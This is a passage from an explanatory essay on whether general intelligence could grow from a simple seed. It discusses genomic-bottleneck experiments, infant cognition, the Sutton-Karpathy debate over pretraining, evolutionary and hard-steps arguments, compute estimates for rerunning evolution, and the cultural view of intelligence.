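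Zador also gave an evolutionary reason to expect innate skill. Suppose that one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If nothing else differs, the first species will win, because more of its young survive the first month and they can breed sooner. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper that Zador co-wrote, put this into a formula:

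p(t+1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is the share of its responses that are correct, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, an animal that gets 94% of its responses right has a 0.6% chance of dying at each step, and one that gets 10% right has a 9% chance. Within several dozen generations of the simulation, animals with high innate ability completely replaced those that had to learn everything.

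Humans don't fit this pattern well. Zador calls them an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, and Shuvaev and colleagues admit that their model doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. Zador argues that learning is useful when the environment changes too fast for the genome to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. So the clearest cases of innate skill come from animals that learn relatively little. A spider that hatches ready to hunt shows that a genome can store a skill, but the argument from biology is about general-purpose learners, and spiders don't learn in that way.

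Zador replies that human abilities depend on much older ones. The basic organisation of the neocortex, the largest part of the human cortex, existed about 100 million years ago, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle missing from a mouse's. He therefore suspected that the AI of 2019 was much further from a mouse than a mouse is from a person. Cannell used a similar observation to argue that the brain's design is simple, but the observation doesn't show how complicated a mouse's seed already is.

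### How the genomic bottleneck works

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has room to specify every connection. A mammal's genome is too small for that, so it can encode only rules for wiring the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful. A network with too many adjustable settings can overfit, fitting its training examples closely but doing badly on new ones. A small genome has no room for the details of particular cases, so it may have to encode rules that work more widely. Zador argues that our genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size. The lungfish is weak evidence for this, because most of its extra DNA consists of repeated sequences.

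Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with two artificial neural networks. The large one, called the p-network (for phenotype), does a task such as recognising pictures. The small one, called the g-network (for genome), takes the labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers give each neuron in the p-network a label made of binary digits, which stand for the marker molecules on a real neuron.
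2. The p-network starts with random connections and trains briefly on its task.
3. The g-network learns to predict the p-network's connection strengths from pairs of labels. It is too small to memorise them all, so it has to find regularities.
4. The g-network generates a complete new set of connections, which replaces the old set in the p-network.
5. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

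They then test a p-network whose connections come straight from the g-network, before training the p-network itself. Its score corresponds to an animal's ability at birth.

In step 3, what the p-network has just learned goes directly into its "genome". This is Lamarckian inheritance, as if a blacksmith's children inherited the strong arms he built through work. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that real evolution doesn't work this way, but think the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution. If learning a behaviour quickly helps animals survive, natural selection can favour genes that make it easier and easier to learn, until it is nearly innate (the Baldwin effect).

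### What the networks could do at birth

One test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The p-network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the researchers generated nearly all of them from g-networks with 1,973 of their own. Another used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing would score 10% on either test.

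| Task | Compression | Score at birth | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, the score at birth fell to 10%. The skill therefore depended on how the connections were arranged, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak ones.

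The method also worked on tasks that a network learns from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a p-network with 3.3 million settings played almost as well in its first game as a fully trained one, even with about 3,500-fold compression. Results in Space Invaders were similar. In HalfCheetah, a simulated animal earns rewards for moving forward. Ordinary networks often learned to make the animal tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks with 4.9-fold compression made it run normally from the start.

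Zador had hoped that squeezing the wiring through a bottleneck would also help with new tasks, but the results were mixed. A g-network trained on handwritten digits did not help in learning to recognise clothes. The p-network learned slightly more slowly than one with random connections, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. G-networks trained on colour photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original connections helped just as much, but the g-networks used 92 times fewer numbers.

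Most of the benefit seemed to come from the network's early layers, which detect simple features. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The researchers found similar evidence for compression in HalfCheetah. When they made gravity 50% stronger, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn their tumbling and sliding.

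To the researchers' surprise, compressed initial wiring raised the p-network's score on the colour photographs before training but didn't make it learn faster. The network followed the same learning curve as a random network, starting from a later point. This is a problem for explaining fast animal learning by innate wiring, because the wiring supplied skill without improving the ability to learn. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that evolution selects for both innate skill and the ability to learn, and that a future version of the method could optimise the learning rules along with the wiring.

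The experiments also achieved far less compression than a human brain needs. A full list of the brain's wiring would be about 580,000 times the size of the genome, so encoding it there would take roughly 160 times the strongest compression that worked in BeamRider. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method should suit large networks, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. But this concerns only the space needed to name the neurons. Experiments on digits and video games can't show whether a brain's useful wiring is regular enough for a small g-network to generate it.

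Later work has developed the method without closing that gap. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version, in which the genome stores a range of likely strengths for each connection and the network draws the actual values at random. This is closer to biology, where genetically identical flies can have different wiring. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the bottleneck to a network made of modules that learn a series of tasks. With direct training, the newest modules had much less regular connections than the older ones. With a g-network, the connections were about equally regular in every module, on two kinds of task. The paper's interpretation is that this regularity protects against overfitting. However, some regularity was almost guaranteed because the same small g-network generated all the modules. Regular wiring is also useful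 only if the network performs well.

### Core knowledge in infants

Evidence from babies has more bearing on human intelligence than evidence from spiders. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that infants start with several systems of core knowledge for objects, agents, number, places and social partners. The object system, for example, represents things as solid bodies that hold together and continue to exist when out of sight. If she is right, children don't have to work out from raw sensation that the world contains objects.

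Babies can't answer questions, so researchers usually measure how long babies look at things, assuming that they look longer at what surprises them. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the box than when it stopped on reaching it. The researchers concluded that the babies knew the box was still there after the screen hid it. Critics answered that the babies had already seen the full swing many times and might have looked longer at it because it was familiar.

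Even if the researchers were right, a baby can learn a lot in five months. Tests on newborns are more informative, but their results are mixed. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke found that four-month-olds who saw the two ends of a rod moving together behind a block seemed to perceive a single rod. When Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a similar test in 1990, the newborns seemed to perceive two separate pieces. This suggests that the ability develops after birth, through learning or further growth. But Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues reported in 2009 that newborns who heard syllables repeated a certain number of times looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects. Babies therefore seem to have some rough sense of number within days of birth.

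A similar dispute concerns faces. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists recognizing face-like shapes in the womb among the abilities that seem to come from development itself. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces and still preferred faces when they first saw them. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys in a similar experiment looked more at hands than at faces and didn't develop the usual face areas in the cortex. Their result suggests that these areas need experience to develop, but it doesn't rule out an innate preference for faces, which might fade if an animal has no chance to use it.

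Researchers can also use artificial learners to test what has to be innate, as in the comparison of vision transformers with newborn chicks. But *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* points out a problem with many such comparisons. The networks usually have no body and passively take in whatever data researchers give them, whereas a young animal's movements affect what it sees.

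Some innate knowledge may also consist of rules for training the brain. Marblestone told Patel that the brain's scoring rules may switch on at different ages, forming a curriculum. He used Byrnes's theory to explain how such rules could apply to things our ancestors never encountered. Suppose the brainstem makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch, using any concept the person has learned. If it learns that the word "spider" often comes before a flinch, hearing "there's a spider on your back" becomes frightening too. A detector that needs very little space in the genome can therefore affect how a person reacts to a sentence. If much of human development works like this, the genome could strongly influence what people learn without containing much knowledge itself.

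### Sutton, Karpathy and pretraining

In late 2025 two prominent AI researchers disagreed about what animals show and what machines should start with. One was Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the rewards. In the September podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested to him that children begin by imitating other people. Sutton disagreed, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes around without anyone giving them examples of the correct movements. He added that squirrels learn about their world without going to school. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

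Sutton therefore thinks that large language models start the wrong way, with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of it. Patel suggested that this gives them a good prior, or initial expectations that experience can later correct. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a first guess about some truth that the learner can check. In his view, a model that only predicts text has no goal, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong. He also argued that methods that learn from experience have always eventually outperformed AI methods built on human knowledge. For example, AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero did better without them.

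Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, replied a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He agreed that nobody has an algorithm that could learn everything from experience alone, and asked whether one can exist. People usually cite AlphaZero and animals as proof that one can. He dismissed AlphaZero because Go is a simple, closed world. He answered the animal example with a newborn zebra, which runs around the savannah and follows its mother within a few dozen minutes. It wouldn't get very far if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. He concluded that DNA gives animals a powerful starting point, and that much of what people call learning is the brain maturing.

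The zebra is a good objection to the idea that animals start blank, but Sutton hadn't quite said that they do. He was describing how animals learn after birth, and he could accept that a zebra inherits the ability to run while holding that it learns everything else by trial and error. He and Karpathy disagree more clearly about what a machine should have in place of evolution. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can use internet text to set billions of connections to useful values, and the system can then learn by trial and error.

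Karpathy's own experience supports this. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that an agent starting with random key presses and clicks gets rewards too rarely to learn anything. Researchers later made progress on such agents by starting from a language model.

Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through DNA, so it seems to supply an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy called this a fair point but said pretraining does both, because a model picks up facts and also develops internal circuits for learning from the text it is currently processing. He thinks the facts probably hold models back, and he would like to remove some of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

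Patel's figures for one language model show how far pretraining is from a genomic bottleneck. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which is 0.07 bits per token but roughly 170 times the size of the human genome. The training text also came from people who already had general intelligence, and evolution had no such source. The success of pretraining is therefore not evidence that general intelligence can develop from a starting point as small as a genome, though pretraining may be an excellent way to start a machine.

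### Whether a compressed prior is still a seed

People who accept the argument from biology can agree with Zador about innate wiring and still defend their conclusion. Everything evolution stored in the genome is part of the seed and fits in under a gigabyte. The middle claim requires a simple seed, not a blank one. Zador himself describes much innate wiring as scaffolding. For example, young rats have neurons that begin to form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to form a map is innate, but its content depends on where the rat goes.

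The bottleneck can also support the case for learning. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals whose genomes are small relative to the complexity of their brains should be more flexible after birth, because learning has to supply what the genome can't. Humans, with their large brains and ordinary-sized genomes, would then need to learn the most. The prediction is still theoretical, but it fits the long human childhood better than the simulation in which innate ability always wins.

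An engineer could also provide a prior without repeating evolution. One way is to write it by hand. Marblestone mentioned the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas for vision systems that would need less training because they are built to assume that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. Another way is to copy it from an animal. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* describes how Nikhil Bhattasali, a student of Zador's, gave a simulated worm about two dozen neurons wired like those of *C. elegans*. The worm learned to swim much faster than it did without that wiring. A third way is to search for a prior automatically, as Shuvaev and colleagues did. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to the rules by which connections change, so the compact seed specifies how a large network should learn. Even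 Sutton likes the idea of letting one machine learn about the world and then copying it as the starting point for the next, which he thinks would avoid a huge amount of repeated learning.

But a small seed, like a short program, can still be very hard to find. In the digit experiment, an ordinary network needed about 20 passes through the training images to reach 98% accuracy. To find the 1,973 numbers that gave a new network 94% accuracy before any training, the researchers ran 500 rounds that each used a sixth of the images, or about 83 passes. Finding the seed therefore took about four times as many passes as learning the task directly.

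Zador's view therefore weakens the middle claim mainly for people who take "simple" to mean easy to write. If "simple" means only short, the human case still supports the claim, because the genome is tiny compared with an adult brain. But the human case gives no reason to think an engineer could write an equally good seed without doing a long search or borrowing the results of one. The weak claim is unaffected, since a machine with much built in could still have general intelligence.

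This view removes what little support biology gave the strong claim. Zador thinks that natural selection pushes animals to learn only what they need to survive, and that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities. If he is right, evolution made humans fast learners partly by narrowing what they learn easily, so they are a poor model for a machine that could improve its own learning without limit.

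## The view that evolution shows the search can be done

If Zador is right that most of the learning behind human intelligence happened before birth, anyone who wants an equally good seed has to search for one. Some philosophers and AI researchers think evolution shows that this search can't be too hard. They argue that evolution produced people without planning, so engineers, who can think ahead, should be able to do it faster, as Turing hoped.

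The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in the 1970s and compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects managed long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced it to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

He concluded that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, unless a disaster prevents it or people decide not to build it.

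Chalmers noted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He replied by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes the second one easier to accept. Anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky must then reject the first. Chalmers found the revised first premise plausible, but it is hard to check because we know of only one case in which evolution produced human-level intelligence.

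### Rerunning evolution or taking shortcuts

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two versions of the argument. In the rerun version, engineers with fast enough computers could match natural selection's search by using evolutionary algorithms, which create many candidate programs, keep the best, vary them and repeat. In the shortcut version, engineers may use any method, and evolution's success is evidence that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find.

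The shortcut version assumes that if evolution could solve a problem, people can too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this assumption has to come from outside the argument, for example from the record of AI research. They add that someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need evolution as evidence.

Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but that people have managed. People have theories and can plan, while evolution has huge populations and a lot of time. If planning gives a big enough advantage, a problem is no harder for engineers than it was for evolution. But Shulman accepts that the advantage may vary from one problem to another.

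Both versions also assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. There is a problem with inferring this from the fact that it did evolve.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Shulman explains the problem by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to navigate. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth, so its presence is evidence that it isn't that hard. Intelligence is different, because if it hadn't evolved here, nobody would be here to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because observations are only made where there are observers. Every evolved civilisation will find that its own planet produced intelligence, even if only one planet in 10^1000 ever does.

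Suppose that the universe has 10^22 habitable planets and that two hypotheses about them seem equally likely at first. On the easy hypothesis, one habitable planet in ten produces observers, so 10^21 planets have them. On the hard hypothesis, one in 10^20 does, so only 100 planets have them. How far the existence of people on Earth favours the easy hypothesis depends on how one reasons:

| Way of reasoning | What it compares | Odds of easy to hard |
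|---|---|---|
| Treat Earth as a random habitable planet | A chance of 1 in 10 with a chance of 1 in 10^20 | 10^19 to 1 |
| Self-sampling assumption | 100% of observers with 100% of observers | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication assumption | 10^21 inhabited planets with 100 | 10^19 to 1 |

Treating Earth as a random planet ignores the selection effect, since nobody could find themselves on a planet without observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group lives on, or comes from, a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Observing that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore not evidence for either hypothesis, and the odds stay even.

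The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. If every inhabited planet has the same number of observers in our situation, the assumption favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10^19. Shulman gives the example of a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one random phone number if it lands heads or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, the coin probably landed tails. Supporters treat existing as something like getting that call. The obvious objection is that the show chooses among people who already exist, but there is no such group from which people are chosen to be born.

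The even odds in the table also depend on the size of the universe. With only 10^12 habitable planets, the hard hypothesis would give about a one in 10^8 chance that a civilisation existed anywhere. The existence of one would then be strong evidence for the easy hypothesis, even under the self-sampling assumption. So the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution most if the universe is big enough for very rare events to happen somewhere.

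The self-indication assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it has implications that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom describe someone whose other evidence makes it a trillion trillion times more likely that only one planet in 10^1000 produces intelligence than that most planets with life do. Under this assumption, that person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. Anyone who initially gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that there are. People who don't want to accept these implications need evidence from the history of life.

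### Clever animals on separate branches

One source of evidence is convergent evolution, in which different lineages independently evolve the same ability. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals on other branches. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated about 100 million years ago, and some researchers rate their intelligence as comparable to that of non-human great apes.

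This makes it unlikely that getting from a worm's nervous system to tool use took extraordinary luck. However, Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons why it isn't conclusive. These animals may have brains that can't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't become a scientist by getting better at chess. Their common ancestor with us already had neurons, which may have evolved only once. It may also have had some obscure feature that made intelligence easier to evolve later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use proteins that the lineages' common ancestor already had.

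These animals also don't show how hard it was for evolution to get from the intelligence of a crow or an elephant to that of a human. The lack of another living species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to get there may take over the niche and wipe out its rivals. Observers would then usually find themselves alone even on a planet where the step is easy.

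### Carter's argument and the hard steps

Timing is another source of evidence. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that it would be odd for the time evolution took and the time Earth stays habitable to be so similar by chance, because evolution and the ageing of stars are such different processes. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On most planets it would never appear, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late.

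In his model, intelligence requires a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared these steps to locks. Suppose a burglar has to pick five locks in an hour, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average, and you hear only about burglars who succeed. In Hanson's example of a successful burglary, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. These times are nearly equal, although the hardest of the three locks is 100 times harder than the easiest. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about as long in a successful burglary.

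The time left over is more informative. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Suppose that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and people arrived with 1.1 billion to spare. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed at least this early is:

(4.4 / 5.5)^*n* = 0.8^*n*

This probability is 21% for seven hard steps, 7% for twelve and about two in ten billion for a hundred. So there could have been several hard steps, but not hundreds. On planets where intelligence evolves, the gaps between hard steps also tend to be similar in length. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

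This helps the evolutionary argument, because the early steps may not matter to an engineer. Shulman points out that nobody has to invent multicellular life to build an AI, because computers already exist. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. A single step in the evolution of brains could have been so hard that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^20.

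Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reversed Carter's method by fixing the number of steps and estimating how long each would take on average. Their main candidates were the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction and intelligence. Because nobody knows roughly how long such steps should take, they first gave equal probability to every order of magnitude between 10^-14 and 10^10 billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers find themselves only on planets where intelligence evolved.

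The update lowered the probability that Earth had started with at least a 1% chance of producing intelligence from 18% to 0.03%. Afterwards, there was an 89% probability that the chance had been below one in 10^24, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe.

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The fossil dates rule out very quick steps but can't distinguish slow steps from almost impossible ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that their upper limit of 10^10 billion years is arbitrary. Lowering it to 10 billion years for each step would give a 50% probability that Earth had started with at least a 1% chance. They consider such a low limit unrealistic, since a step might depend on a rare combination of many changes. If a step needs *N* features, each either present or absent, the chance of hitting the right combination falls as 2^-*N*.

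Even if the researchers are right that intelligent life is rare, the difficulty of evolving brains may not be the reason. When they considered only the origin of life and of complex cells, they still found just a 4% probability that Earth had started with at least a 1% chance of getting through both. Intelligent life could therefore be extremely rare even if intelligence is fairly easy to evolve once animals exist, and an engineer can skip those two earlier steps.

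### Whether Earth simply wasn't ready

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think there may have been no hard steps. In their view, humans appeared late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. They estimate that humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. Oxygen has stayed that high for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history, so humans couldn't have survived long-term before then. An open fire needs more oxygen, about 88% of today's level. Complex cells and animals needed less than humans do, but there was probably too little oxygen for them too during about the first half of Earth's history.

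Supporters of hard steps also point out that events such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other lineages may have made the same step and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* seems to have captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts of itself within the last 140 million years. Biologists had long thought that complex cells did this only once, more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them. A successful first lineage can also stop others from following by taking the available resources or changing the environment. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have done this to other hominins.

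Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. A lack of oxygen can explain why humans didn't evolve earlier, but that doesn't show they were likely to evolve once there was enough. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last steps couldn't happen until there was enough oxygen. Faster steps became more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of more than 60% that the chance of intelligent life was below one in 10^12. Mills and colleagues therefore weaken Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is rare without giving much reason to think it is common.

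Another reason some scientists keep the hard-steps model is that, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, it gives the simplest explanation of why nobody has found signs of intelligent aliens. Mills and colleagues answer that most people who search for aliens aren't puzzled by this, because they have searched so little of the sky.

### The cost of running evolution again

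The rerun version also requires that engineers could get enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the amount needed by counting neurons. There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time, and a fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, which gives 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year.

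Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 operations with a simple model and up to about 10^10 with a very detailed one. More abstract models could need as few as one. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The low end doesn't quite match their own inputs, since even one operation per second for each neuron comes to 10^34 after speeding everything up a billion times. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10^16. Computers had been getting ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take roughly a century to reach even 10^31.

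In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used similar reasoning in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her "evolution anchor" was a total of about 10^41 operations. Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates, and multiplying them by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives comparable totals of between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51, or at least 3 × 10^41 with the higher low end.

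AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That training run was among the largest with a public estimate. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Even if a more recent run used 100 times as much computing as Grok 4, Cotra's figure would still be 2 trillion times larger.

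But engineers wouldn't have to repeat everything evolution did. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it involved things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. It keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it can get stuck on designs that a person would abandon. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no good way to estimate the reduction. A reduction of 15 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's total down to the size of existing training runs, while a reduction of 5 would leave it far out of reach.

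The total could be higher, because these estimates cover only nervous systems, and animals also need bodies and a world to live in. Evolution took place in the physical world, but engineers would have to simulate one. If the simulation had to be accurate down to the smallest particles, no conceivable computer could run it. Using robots in the real world instead might take millions of years, because robots can't operate faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a simple artificial world designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but experiments in digital evolution have been far too small to show what kind of world would produce general intelligence.

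Rerunning evolution could take even more computation if intelligence evolved on Earth partly by luck. If only one planet in 10^20 gets through the steps that engineers have to repeat, they might need to rerun evolution about 10^20 times. Using Cotra's estimate for a single run, that would take 10^61 operations. The rerun version is therefore not much help to anyone planning to build an AI now. The shortcut version avoids this computation, but only if there are shortcuts.

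### The argument that our existence was a lucky exception

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on an online forum, argues that there may be no shortcuts. It relies on an analogy with NP-complete problems, which are puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but seem very hard to find. In the worst case, the time every known method takes grows extremely fast with the size of the puzzle. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for them all, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. General intelligence would be a similar "magic wand", since anyone who had it could use it on every other problem.

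The post therefore conjectures that the work needed to find the most intelligent program of a given length grows exponentially with that length. Human intelligence would then be hard to explain, because evolution had limited resources too. The post suggests that evolution got lucky. In an infinite universe, even a search with a tiny chance of success succeeds somewhere, and observers exist only where it does.

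By one rough estimate, between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth, far too few to try all 2^80,000 ten-kilobyte programs. To find a design of that size, evolution must have either followed a path of small improvements or been extremely lucky. Biologists can trace such paths for many organs, but they still can't fully explain why evolution didn't stall on the way to human intelligence.

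The post also suggests how a lucky search could fit the timing. It divides human intelligence into an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy part to use the hard part. This is possible and consistent with the limit of one hard step since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but there is no independent evidence for the hard part. One commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem solving and some understanding of other minds, so any hard step probably came earlier.

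Other commenters objected to the analogy itself. They argued that exponential growth describes what happens as problems get larger, so human-level intelligence might still be small enough to find, and that an engineer needs only a program that works, not the best one of its length. The post's author agreed that the growth rate alone couldn't show whether human-level AI was feasible, and described the argument as "handwaving". Other researchers have tried to prove that machine learning faces a barrier of this kind, but the post's argument remains a conjecture supported by an analogy.

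If the conjecture were true, engineers could still copy the existing solution, the human brain. According to the post, they would reverse-engineer it, keep the hard part and improve the easy part. Developers already borrow from people less directly, by training language models on human text.

### Possibility in principle

Even if only one planet in 10^20 produces general intelligence, that planet proves it is possible in principle, so selection effects don't undermine this claim. They do matter for how likely a search is to succeed and how much it might cost, and a company needs to know both when deciding whether to fund one.

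Selection effects also affect the outer loop much more than the inner one. We can't infer from our own existence how lucky evolution was to find the human genome. But the selection effect requires only that somebody develops into an observer, and billions of fertilised eggs have grown into people who can learn physics, languages and trades. We can therefore be confident that a good enough seed reliably develops into a general-purpose learner, even if finding the first one took a vast number of failed attempts across the universe. The middle claim requires only such a seed. The strong claim also requires the learner to keep finding better seeds, and if the search that produced us depended on luck, the learner might need the same luck again.

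## The view that general intelligence comes from culture

Everyone who has grown from an egg into a general-purpose learner had help. Other people taught them a language and a way of counting, and anyone who went on to study physics relied on centuries of earlier work. Supporters of the cultural view think most of what looks like one person's general intelligence comes from this inheritance. If they are right, no individual has ever bootstrapped general intelligence, and the best example of bootstrapping is a society.

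The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a well-known case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He writes about cumulative culture, in which each generation adds a little to what it learned from the last. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide could still harm people years later. A clever person who skipped the slow steps would notice nothing wrong and might decide they were pointless, so it is safer to copy the whole procedure, even without understanding it.

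### Copying and cleverness

Henrich also uses an imaginary example to compare the value of copying with the value of cleverness. Geniuses work out a certain invention once in 10 lifetimes, and Butterflies only once in 1,000. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. If a friend has the invention, the learner manages to copy it half the time. The share of Geniuses who have the invention, *p*, settles where:

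p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p

This gives 18%. For the Butterflies, the equation is:

p = 0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.5p)^10]

This gives 99.9%. As long as few people have the invention, each Butterfly who has it passes it on to about five others, so it spreads. Each Genius who has it passes it on to only 0.5 others on average, so it keeps dying out, like the disturbance in Turing's subcritical atomic pile.

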